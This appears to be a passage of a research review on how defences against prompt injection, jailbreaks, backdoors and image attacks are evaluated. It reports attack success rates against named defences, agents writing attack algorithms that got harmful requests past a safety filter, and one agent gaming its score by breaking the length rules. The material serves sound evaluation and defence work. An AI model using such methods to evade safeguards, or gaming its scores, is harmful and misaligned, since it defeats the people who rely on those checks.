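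| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, standard | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

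PIGuard and MELON both blocked the standard injection completely on Gemini, but the search still got past them in most cases. Keeping MELON's check secret helped only a little. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the check and 95% of the time with details of how MELON worked. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the success rate from 75% to just under 50%. The team expected more runs to raise these figures but did not test this.

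The three training defences mostly learned from attacks prepared in advance, rather than from new ones computed against the model throughout training. Their results therefore do not necessarily contradict the good record of adversarial training on images.

People were the most successful attackers. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the random search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

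The team left out defences that set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, the attack could not have worked against these defences because the attacker's text could not change which actions the agent took. The results therefore don't show that every kind of defence fails.

### AutoDojo: a weaker attacker and stricter defences

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, including four that limit what the agent may do, and gave their attacker much less help. The attacker has no access to the target model's weights or reasoning, or to information about which defence is running. The only feedback given to the optimiser model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is how many times an injection succeeded across several user requests. The optimiser suggests why earlier versions failed and writes a new one, six times in all. The table shows success rates for two of the five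 target models, and its last four defences are the ones that limit the agent's actions.

| Defence | GPT-4o mini, standard | GPT-4o mini, adaptive | GPT-5.4 mini, standard | GPT-5.4 mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
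| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

The adaptive attack sometimes does worse than the standard injection because Ma and colleagues required it to produce new text. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher figure in each pair is the fairer estimate. That figure is still a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

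An attack that adapts isn't necessarily strong. Ma and colleagues also ran four earlier adaptive attacks with the same number of trials, and the best of them succeeded in only 23.1% of cases on the undefended GPT-4o mini, compared with 58.6% for the standard injection. Two of the four normally involve training an attacker model for much longer, and with that longer training they improved against nearly every defence.

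CaMeL and ROPE held up well because they track where the details of an action came from, rather than relying on recognising malicious text. They can therefore block a payment if the account number came from an untrusted document, even if the document looks innocent. Attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time on each of the five models, but on GPT-4o mini the defence also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.7% to 26.3%.

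*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an attacker that tried to extract secrets and adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary program code checked each answer before the user received it.

These results are encouraging, but defences of this kind have had less testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most of their headline results come from fixed benchmarks, and that nobody has tested them against a standard, independent set of adaptive attacks. AutoDojo supplies one adaptive attack, with a small budget. It probably also understates the danger for Progent and DRIFT, because the team developed the injections against a cheaper version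 of each defence than the one it tested.

The attack success rate also varies with the user's request, which the average does not show. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user spelled out the whole task, and in 54.2% of cases where the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, such as a to-do list. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared with most of the filters and prompt-based defences.

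### One round or fifteen

Jain and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from seeing the defender's earlier answers. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, including protecting a password and assessing a paper whose authors may have forged a reviewer's score. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. Only the attacker retained information from previous rounds.

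In the first round, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, it was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gave the range as 8.3% to 19.0%. The rate was still rising at round 15, the limit the team had set to save computation.

Jain and colleagues tested whether repetition alone explained much of this rise, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. They ran three scenarios with and without the attacker's memory, allowing 15 attempts in both cases. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests with its memory and none of 36 without it, so in these scenarios at least, it succeeded by learning from the defender's answers.

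Opus and Gemini have opposite weaknesses that their overall rates don't show. In a larger follow-up on two scenarios, Opus gave away the password in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. Gemini accepted the forged score in 26 of 60, compared with none for Opus and one for GPT-5.4. Adding a paragraph that told the defenders to trust the original task over later additions reduced successful forgeries from 13 in 45 to none, but they leaked the password just as often as before. A benchmark containing only one of these scenarios would have led to very different conclusions about the models and the added paragraph.

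### Agents that write the attack algorithm

The random search and AutoDojo use language models to write attack text. The agents in *Claudini* instead wrote algorithms that search for attack text, with access to the target's gradients. One target was the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. For each of 50 test requests, the attack had to make the model output one fixed word instead of its answer.

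The best earlier automated method succeeded on 82% of the requests, even after automatic tuning. The best algorithms from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded on 100%. The agents had developed these algorithms on smaller, unrelated models, where the task was to make the model output random strings of tokens. An evaluator who had tried only the existing methods would have concluded that the defence could resist attacks on 18% of the requests, when in fact those methods were too weak.

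The agents also attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that filters harmful requests. Their best algorithm got 80% of 40 new harmful requests past the filter, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. Late in one run, the agent started to game its training score, for example by using attack strings longer than the rules allowed. Testing on new requests exposed this, because the apparent gains disappeared.

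*Claudini* proposes that withstanding such agents should be the minimum requirement for any new defence. This is reasonable for models whose weights anyone can download, and an automated test would make results depend less on the skill of whoever runs it. But passing it would not be enough, because the agents' algorithms need gradients and the test would miss attacks that work without them. One such attack, the random search in *The Attacker Moves Second*, beat the same model in 96% of cases on a different task.

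### Why these problems are harder than image robustness

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move from images to language models has made progress harder to achieve and to measure. An image attack has a clear goal, which is to make the model assign a wrong label, and a limit on how much it can change the image. A jailbreak has no such goal or limit, because people disagree about which answers are harmful and almost any text could be an attack. Some successful jailbreaks are trivial, such as getting the model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker supplied.

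This vagueness also makes defences harder to build. Adversarial training and certificates work on images because researchers can state exactly which changes they want to resist, and can use gradients to find the worst ones. With text, the goal and the set of permitted inputs have no precise definition, and gradients are a poor guide. Researchers therefore tend to train against known attacks or add filters, but can't say how much protection this provides.

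Evaluation is also less reliable, partly because evaluators often use language models to judge results, and these models make mistakes. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test. If a commercial service combines a model with several hidden filters, an evaluator can't tell which part stopped an attack.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a language model only has to avoid certain answers in every context, while a classifier has to use the label "cat" correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack, but Rando and colleagues answer that this shows improvement against typical attacks, not the worst ones.

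Rando and colleagues' argument applies more fully to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. As they acknowledge, the goal of an injection is often clear, and a benchmark such as AgentDojo can check whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. But attackers can write whatever they like, so the search for the strongest attack remains open-ended. Rando and colleagues recommend studying small, precisely defined problems alongside demonstrations of real-world harm.

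### How much can the attacker spend?

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker with ample computing power because it tests whether each defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. It argues that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day.

Ma and colleagues object that this shows only what can be broken in principle. Someone attacking a deployed agent usually can't see its weights, its reasoning or a detector's internal scores. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that repeated attempts also cost money and may attract attention. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) goes further, arguing that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, since perfect robustness is out of reach.

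The objection is sound against results that depend on gradients, at least for models whose weights are private. It is weaker against the random search, which needed few queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, its successful runs took a median of 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, so Spotlighting added almost no work for the attacker, while PIGuard more than tripled it. The human competition also suggests that a defence can slow attackers down without stopping them. In one scenario, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini, but had no such effect on GPT-5.

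Stating the attacker's budget would let evaluators compare defences on equal terms. Suppose attackers beat defence A in 5% of cases after ten queries and 90% after 500, and defence B in 20% and 40%. A is better for a service that blocks users after ten suspicious messages, and B is better where attackers can keep trying. A success rate reported without a budget can favour either defence. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many jailbreak evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, so they compare attacks that had unequal resources.

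It would also help to explain why published results differ so much. Adaptive attacks on PIGuard succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but only 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash in AutoDojo. The two papers differed in their models, tasks, number of queries, feedback and how they installed the detector. The number of attempts may not be the main reason. On GPT-4o mini, doubling AutoDojo's rounds from six to twelve raised its success rate against PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%. Giving the optimiser the detector's scores and the reason each injection had failed lowered the rate to 23.4%.

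Evaluators would have to state more than the number of queries, because an attacker might do a lot of computation on a substitute model and send only a few queries to the target. *Risk Under Pressure* counts the total computation and finds that attacks developed this way can transfer to the target using a fraction of the computation. A useful budget would therefore include the number of queries, the amount of computation, and what the attacker knows and sees.

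*RAISED* (2026) describes a new defence against prompt injection. Its developers tried an adaptive attack, but the attack never received a useful signal to learn from. They rightly did not count its failure as evidence of robustness, and they limited their claims to fixed attacks.

The effort needed to find an attack is also a poor guide to the effort needed to reuse it. In the replay experiment by Jain and colleagues, saved inputs fooled the original model again in about two-thirds of trials. One well-funded attacker could therefore pay for the search and share the resulting inputs with others, who would need only a few queries each.

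## Errors in deciding what counts as a successful defence

Even a strong attack gives a misleading score if the evaluator counts the outcomes wrongly. Evaluators have credited filters with refusals that came from the model they were protecting, and have counted useless answers as successful jailbreaks.

### Who refused, the guardrail or the model?

A guardrail is a filter that checks each prompt before the model receives it. If it blocks a prompt, the user gets a fixed refusal message. If it lets the prompt through, the model may still refuse because of its own safety training. Published results usually count both kinds of refusal as successes for the guardrail.

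Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted them separately. They identified the guardrail's blocks by searching for its exact refusal message, and used a judge model to find refusals among the remaining answers. The guardrail's own share is then:

$$\text{guardrail's share} = \frac{\text{guardrail blocks}}{\text{guardrail blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

One test used 100 harmful requests to attack InternVL3, a small open model that accepts text and pictures. The guardrail was WildGuard, which handles only text. Each request was disguised by scattering its words through an unfinished program that the model had to complete.

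| Outcome | Prompts |
|---|---|
| WildGuard blocked the prompt | 28 |
| InternVL3 refused | 21 |
| InternVL3 refused but also gave a partly harmful answer | 13 |
| InternVL3 gave a harmful answer | 35 |
| InternVL3 neither refused nor gave a harmful answer | 3 |

InternVL3 refused 34 prompts (21 + 13), so WildGuard's share of the refusals was 28/62, or 45%. The attack success rate was 48% (13 + 35) with WildGuard and 57% without it. WildGuard blocked 28 prompts but reduced successful attacks by only nine, a difference too small to be statistically significant with 100 prompts. Because WildGuard passes on unblocked prompts unchanged, roughly 19 of the 28 attacks it blocked would probably have failed anyway.

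When the attacker wrote the requests, undisguised, in a picture, WildGuard blocked none of the 100, but InternVL3 itself refused 91. With a guardrail that also examines pictures, all 100 were refused, 99 of them by the guardrail. Someone comparing only the totals, 91% and 100%, would think the two guardrails were about equally good. The difference is clear with Pixtral, a model that often answers such requests. Its attack success rate was 60% with no guardrail, 59% with WildGuard and 2% with the guardrail that examines pictures.

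WildGuard's share rose to 99% when the evaluators gave it the original request instead of the disguised one. It blocked 98 prompts, and attack success fell to 1%. A guardrail in real use would not receive the original request, because the attacker sends only the disguised version.

The same mistake can make other defences look more effective than they are. ECSO has the model check its own answer and, if the answer is harmful, write a new one from a caption of the attached picture. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO seemed to cut attack success by 63 percentage points, but the reduction was only three points when ECSO received only what the attacker had sent. Zhang and colleagues traced the error to evaluation code that stores just one version of each prompt. They also checked the code of four other projects and a benchmark. The mistake would be easy to make in some of them, but they found no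 published figure that it had inflated.

### Judges that count nonsense or miss harm

The figures of 48% and 57% also depend on the judge that decided which answers were harmful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that the automated judges of the time rated jailbreaks much more effective than people did. One reason is that jailbreaks that get round safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so it agrees to help but gives vague or useless instructions. A judge that checks only for agreement counts this as a success. The StrongREJECT evaluator therefore scores both the model's willingness to help and the usefulness of its answer.

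Judges can also miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with people's verdicts on 596 answers from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A classifier trained for the task flagged 97.4% of the harmful answers (its recall), and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general chat models had precisions of 81% to 94%, but their recall ranged from 65% down to 6%.

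Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, of which 200 are harmful, and the judges perform as they did in Gao's test. The classifier would flag about 233 answers, giving a measured attack success rate of 23%. The chat model with the lowest recall would flag about 12 of the harmful answers and one to three harmless ones, giving a rate of about 1%. A defence would look far better under the second judge, even though both judged the same answers.

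If an evaluator knows both error rates, the true rate follows from the reported one:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For the classifier, this gives 23.3% × 0.835/0.974, or 20%. Gao recommends publishing both precision and recall but using only precision to correct the success rate. Correcting only for precision works well enough for the classifier, but would leave the weakest chat model's figure near 1%.

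Judges may be less accurate on answers produced by attacks than on the answers used to validate them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that five attack methods had drawn from four models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. HarmBench's classifier correctly labelled 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unaltered requests.

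The comparison with a coin flip applies only to difficult cases. To save effort, the team labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The labellers also counted attempts to comply as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't work. StrongREJECT uses a stricter standard, so some disagreements between people and judges may come from different definitions of harm.

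Attacks that make many attempts can exploit a judge's mistakes without being designed to. Best-of-N sends many slightly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and counts the request as broken if the judge flags any of the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would on average produce ten false successes in 10,000 attempts. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the rates were corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The team recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

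Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they make some of the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Better instructions help more. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six evaluation methods on the same underlying model and found large differences in how well they matched human labels. StrongREJECT did consistently well on both datasets, perhaps because it assesses refusal and the quality of the answer separately. But many of the answers StrongREJECT flagged in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were harmless.

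Zhang and colleagues had four judges score the same stored answers, and the resulting attack success rates differed by a factor of two to four. The judges disagreed mainly about answers that contained the outline of an attack but not its harmful content. But all four agreed on whether the defence ECSO seemed to lower the rate. Comparisons made with a single judge are therefore more trustworthy than the rates, provided the judge makes similar errors on both sides of the comparison. This condition may not hold for defences that change how a model writes. Circuit Breakers, for example, trains a model to produce gibberish in response to dangerous requests, and the coin-flip study did not test judges on such answers.

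### Classifiers that stand in for people

Some defences aim to protect the people whose photographs were used to train a model. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a face-recognition model and an image generator to reconstruct a recognisable face of someone in the training data. Researchers usually measure the attack's success by using a separate classifier, Inception-v3, in place of a human observer and counting how often it identifies the reconstructed face as the intended person.

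Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, scored the same reconstructed faces with the standard classifier and an adversarially trained version. The table shows how often each classifier identified the intended person in faces reconstructed from FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. MID, Trap-MID and NegLS are privacy defences.

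| Attacked model | Standard classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| MID | 39.1% | 21.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 23.2% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Adversarial training roughly halves the leakage of private faces as measured with the standard classifier, but nearly doubles it as measured with the other classifier. A third measure, the distance between the reconstructed and real faces in another face-recognition network's representation, is almost the same for the adversarially trained model (0.849) and the undefended model (0.806).

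Smith and colleagues think the visual features each classifier uses explain this. An ordinary classifier can identify a person from faint patterns that people don't notice, so it may recognise a reconstruction that looks like nobody and miss a good likeness that lacks those patterns. Adversarial training makes a classifier rely more on visible features such as the shape of the face. This suggests the adversarially trained classifier is closer to human judgement, but Smith and colleagues treat neither classifier as correct, and nobody asked people whether they recognised the faces.

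The three privacy defences rank in the same order under both classifiers, apart from a near tie between MID and Trap-MID. The choice of classifier matters most when a defence changes which features the model uses, as adversarial training does.

### Attacked images that also mislead people

Robust accuracy on images has a similar weakness, because the evaluator assumes that the original label still fits after the attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption for the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which mislabelled 2,629 of 10,000 images under AutoAttack.

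Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal. Each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so poor image quality alone doesn't explain the mistakes.

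Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273). So a change within the usual budget of 8/255 can alter the correct label. The team estimates that people would label about 90% of all the attacked images correctly, so 100% accuracy would be an unreasonable target.

The corrected figure is uncertain because the raters were few and belonged to the team that had built the network. They also checked only the network's errors, so the correction could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 images counted as correct may no longer fit their labels either. AutoAttack produces different images for each network, so the figure can't be compared with other networks' scores unless people check those images too.

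### Blocking attacks by blocking ordinary work

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. *APEX* (2026) compared a new defence of the same name with eight existing ones on AgentDojo, and measured how many of the user's tasks the agent still completed. All the tests used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows seven of the nine defences.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
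|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 73.8% | 17.0% |
| Spotlighting | 94.9% | 87.0% | 0.2% |
| Tool Filter | 21.7% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| TaskShield | 43.3% | 49.8% | 0.3% |
| MELON | 51.6% | 39.0% | 0.6% |
| CaMeL | 76.3% | 74.9% | 1.1% |
| Progent | 87.6% | 77.7% | 0.6% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 80.3% | 0.0% |

Tool Filter, which limits the agent to tools chosen before it reads any untrusted text, had the same attack success rate as Spotlighting. But the agent completed only about a fifth of its ordinary tasks with Tool Filter, and nearly all of them with Spotlighting.

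*APEX* combines security and usefulness in one number by subtracting the attack success rate from the share of tasks completed under attack. On AgentDojo, Tool Filter scores 22.3, below the 56.8 for no defence, and Spotlighting scores 86.8, above the 80.3 for APEX. The subtraction counts one failed task as equal to one successful attack, which would be a poor assumption for an agent that can move money.

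Measuring usefulness doesn't make up for testing with a weak attack. Spotlighting looks excellent in this table, but 51.1% of attacks succeeded against it on another benchmark in the same study. How much a defence reduces usefulness also varies with the model. With CaMeL, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by about 12 percentage points here, but by about 40 points when Ma and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o mini.

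The choice of harmless requests also affects how often a filter appears to block them wrongly. Zhang and colleagues found that WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones. The 13% rate is a better estimate of wrongful blocking in daily use, since the 78% rate reflects the filter's poor handling of borderline cases. Llama Guard 3, another text filter, blocked only 1 of the ordinary requests and 10 of the borderline ones, but it caught 81 of 100 undisguised harmful requests, while WildGuard caught all 100.

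Researchers often do not report a defence's drawbacks. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. About 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported the attack success rate. Only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported accuracy on clean inputs, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a model that has no backdoor.

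Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences. On CIFAR-100, with 0.5% of the training images poisoned, AIBD cut the average attack success rate to 0.0% but also cut clean accuracy to 3.5%. Its clean accuracy was just as low when there was no attack. BadExpert had 81.0% clean accuracy but a 66.8% attack success rate.

A defence may reduce clean accuracy more on one dataset than on another. With Metasift, clean accuracy was about 71% on ImageNet, where almost no attacks succeeded, but only 9% to 13% on CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so tuning might have given better results. However, someone applying a defence to a new dataset may also have to start from the defaults.

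### The figures an evaluation should include

The attack success rate alone exposes none of these errors, but a few extra figures would.

| Possible error | Figures that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The guardrail gets credit for the model's refusals | Attack success with no guardrail, and separate counts of guardrail blocks and model refusals |
| The guardrail receives text that the attacker never sent | Attack success when every part of the defence receives only the attacker's input |
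| The judge flags harmless answers or misses harmful ones | Precision and recall against human labels for this attack and defence, and the number of attempts per request |
| The result depends on which classifier stands in for people | Scores from two differently trained classifiers, and people's verdicts on a sample |
| The attack changes what an image shows | The share of attacked images that people still label correctly, including images the model got right |
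| The defence blocks ordinary work | Tasks completed and harmless requests refused, with and without the defence, and the added running time |

Most of these figures need little extra work because evaluators already store the answers. Most of the work is in human labelling. If people check 100 flagged answers and find 80 harmful, the judge's precision is 80%, give or take about eight points. Recall takes more work because people must also read answers the judge did not flag, and nearly all of those may be harmless.

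In tests with InternVL3, WildGuard stopped about nine attacks that would otherwise have succeeded for every 100 disguised requests, and it blocked 13 of every 100 ordinary requests. These figures are enough for a rough decision. If a service received 100 disguised requests among 10,000 ordinary ones, and its users resembled the test set, WildGuard would stop about nine attacks and block about 1,300 ordinary requests.

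## Measuring the distance, number and worst cases of adversarial inputs

Even with a strong attack and correctly counted successes, robust accuracy shows only whether the attack found an adversarial example for each image within one budget. It doesn't show how small a change would have been enough, how many other changes would have worked, or which inputs are the weakest. Researchers have proposed ways to measure all three.

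### Accuracy as a curve

Suppose the smallest changes that make a classifier mislabel five images are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 30, in units of 1/255. The 0 belongs to an image that the classifier already gets wrong. Its accuracy is then 80% with no attack, 60% at a budget of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255. Doing this for every budget gives a robustness curve:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i) > \varepsilon\big]$$

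Here N is the number of images and d(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel image x. The indicator **1** equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The robust accuracy on a leaderboard is one point on this curve.

Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting robustness as a curve over a range of perturbation budgets instead of at a single budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one budget, and five examined a wide range.

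The choice of budget can determine which defence has the highest accuracy. Risse and colleagues measured the accuracy of five small CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity attacks. The "robust loss" method in the table trains a network to lower a computed bound on its worst-case loss, and the two margin methods push the decision boundary away from the training images.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
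|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin, with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin, for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. If accuracy fell linearly between the first two budgets, the curves for adversarial training and the robust loss would cross at about 2/255. All three budgets are within the range researchers normally use for CIFAR-10, so a designer could have chosen any of them without seeming to cheat.

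Testing at a few more budgets makes a misleading result less likely but can't rule it out. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

The curve can also show that a defence was fitted too closely to its test. On two of the datasets, the curve for one of the margin methods changed slope at about the training budget. This could happen if training moved the decision boundary just far enough from each image to pass the test. The score at the training budget would look good, but an attacker with a slightly larger budget would succeed much more often.

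### Attacks that look for the smallest change

PGD works within a fixed perturbation budget, so an evaluator who wants a curve of accuracy against budget has to run it again for each budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. One version keeps a working radius for each image, shrinks it after a success, enlarges it after a failure, and saves the smallest successful change. A single run gives a distance for every image, and the evaluator can plot the whole curve from those distances.

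The attack can miss the smallest change, so the measured curve, like any single robust accuracy, is an upper bound on the true one.

Scionis and colleagues tried to tighten this bound by combining attacks. They ran seven minimum-norm algorithms with several starting points and target classes, and kept the smallest distance found for each image. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier. Running every attack takes many queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network, so they also built combinations that use fewer. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack brings the curve closest to the frontier per query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

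They chose the combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. Over the whole curve, the 12,000-query combination came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack did on all 13 models for L1 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes), 12 for L2 and 10 for L-infinity. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so they ran it at about ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. These lines make AutoAttack look weaker than it is wherever its true curve is below them.

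A comparison at the standard budgets avoids that problem, but its results are mixed. For L2, the new combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models and lowered measured accuracy by a further 1.5 percentage points on average. For L-infinity, the norm that most defences target, it did at least as well on only five models, and AutoAttack's measured accuracies were 0.2 points lower on average. Someone who cares only about L-infinity attacks at 8/255 would gain nothing from switching. The new combination's advantage is that it also provides the rest of the curve and lets evaluators choose how much computation to use.

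All the attacks in the collection rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can't fairly test defences that mask gradients. Estimates of distance that use gradients without running an attack, such as CLEVER, need less computation but have the same limitation.

### Ranking defences without choosing a budget

The ranking of serious defences can change with the perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten L2 budgets and found that 17 of them moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places as the L-infinity budget varied. Some of this movement matters little. At very small budgets, the ranking nearly matches the ranking by clean accuracy. At very large ones, nearly every model's accuracy is close to zero, so tiny differences can move a model several places. Among the L-infinity models, only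 one pair reversed order beyond the standard budget.

They propose ranking models by the area under the curve instead. This area equals the average distance d(x), where d(x) is zero for images the model already gets wrong. To put models on a common scale, they divide each model's area by that of a hypothetical ideal defence that matches the best model on every image.

Suppose fooling model A takes changes of at least 4 and 10 on two images, and fooling model B takes changes of at least 6 on both. Their average distances are 7 and 6. Fooling the ideal defence would take changes of 6 and 10, an average of 8, so A scores 7/8, or 87.5%, and B scores 6/8, or 75%. Yet if the attacker has a budget of 5, B classifies both images correctly and A classifies only one correctly.

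The same reversal occurs with real networks. One CIFAR-10 model, trained against L-infinity attacks, has 70.3% accuracy at the standard L2 budget of 0.5. Another, trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, has 58.9%. The second model has a slightly higher area score, 60.4% to 59.5%, because it is more accurate at larger budgets. The first model's lead of more than 11 points at the standard budget clearly disappears on the area score, but with only 1,000 test images, a difference of less than one point is weak evidence that the second model is better overall.

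The area score still involves a choice of budget, because it gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the ideal defence fails completely. The largest of these budgets may allow changes that alter what a picture shows. A few images with very large distances can also raise the average even if other images remain easy to attack. The score also depends on which models are compared, because a new defence that improves on the ideal one lowers the scores of the other defences. A designer who knows roughly what an attacker can do should look at the part of the curve that covers those attacks.

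The score also does not combine different norms. The model that ranked first under L-infinity ranked 16th of 20 under L2, and a model trained against L1 attacks ranked first under L1 but 16th under L-infinity.

An evaluator can use the curves to reject a weak defence early, because more queries can only lower a measured curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, another 8,000 queries can't move it above the older one. A much better attack on the older defence could still change the order.

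### How many changes would work?

An image with one adversarial example within the budget and an image with a billion of them both count as failures. The obvious way to tell them apart is to try random changes and count the errors. This gives probabilistic robustness, the chance that the classifier is right after a random change δ:

$$PR(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

Probabilistic robustness is a useful measure when nobody is attacking. If a camera's noise resembles the random changes and the classifier's probabilistic robustness is 99.99%, the classifier will misread about one picture in 10,000 because of noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that networks should be trained to resist most changes instead of all of them, because adversarial training is too conservative and needs much more computation.

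Accuracy under random noise is a poor measure of resistance to an attacker, who uses gradients to find the rare perturbations that cause errors. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) describes adversarial examples within an L2 budget as far too rare to count by random sampling. A network can therefore classify almost every input correctly under random noise and still fall to 0% accuracy under PGD.

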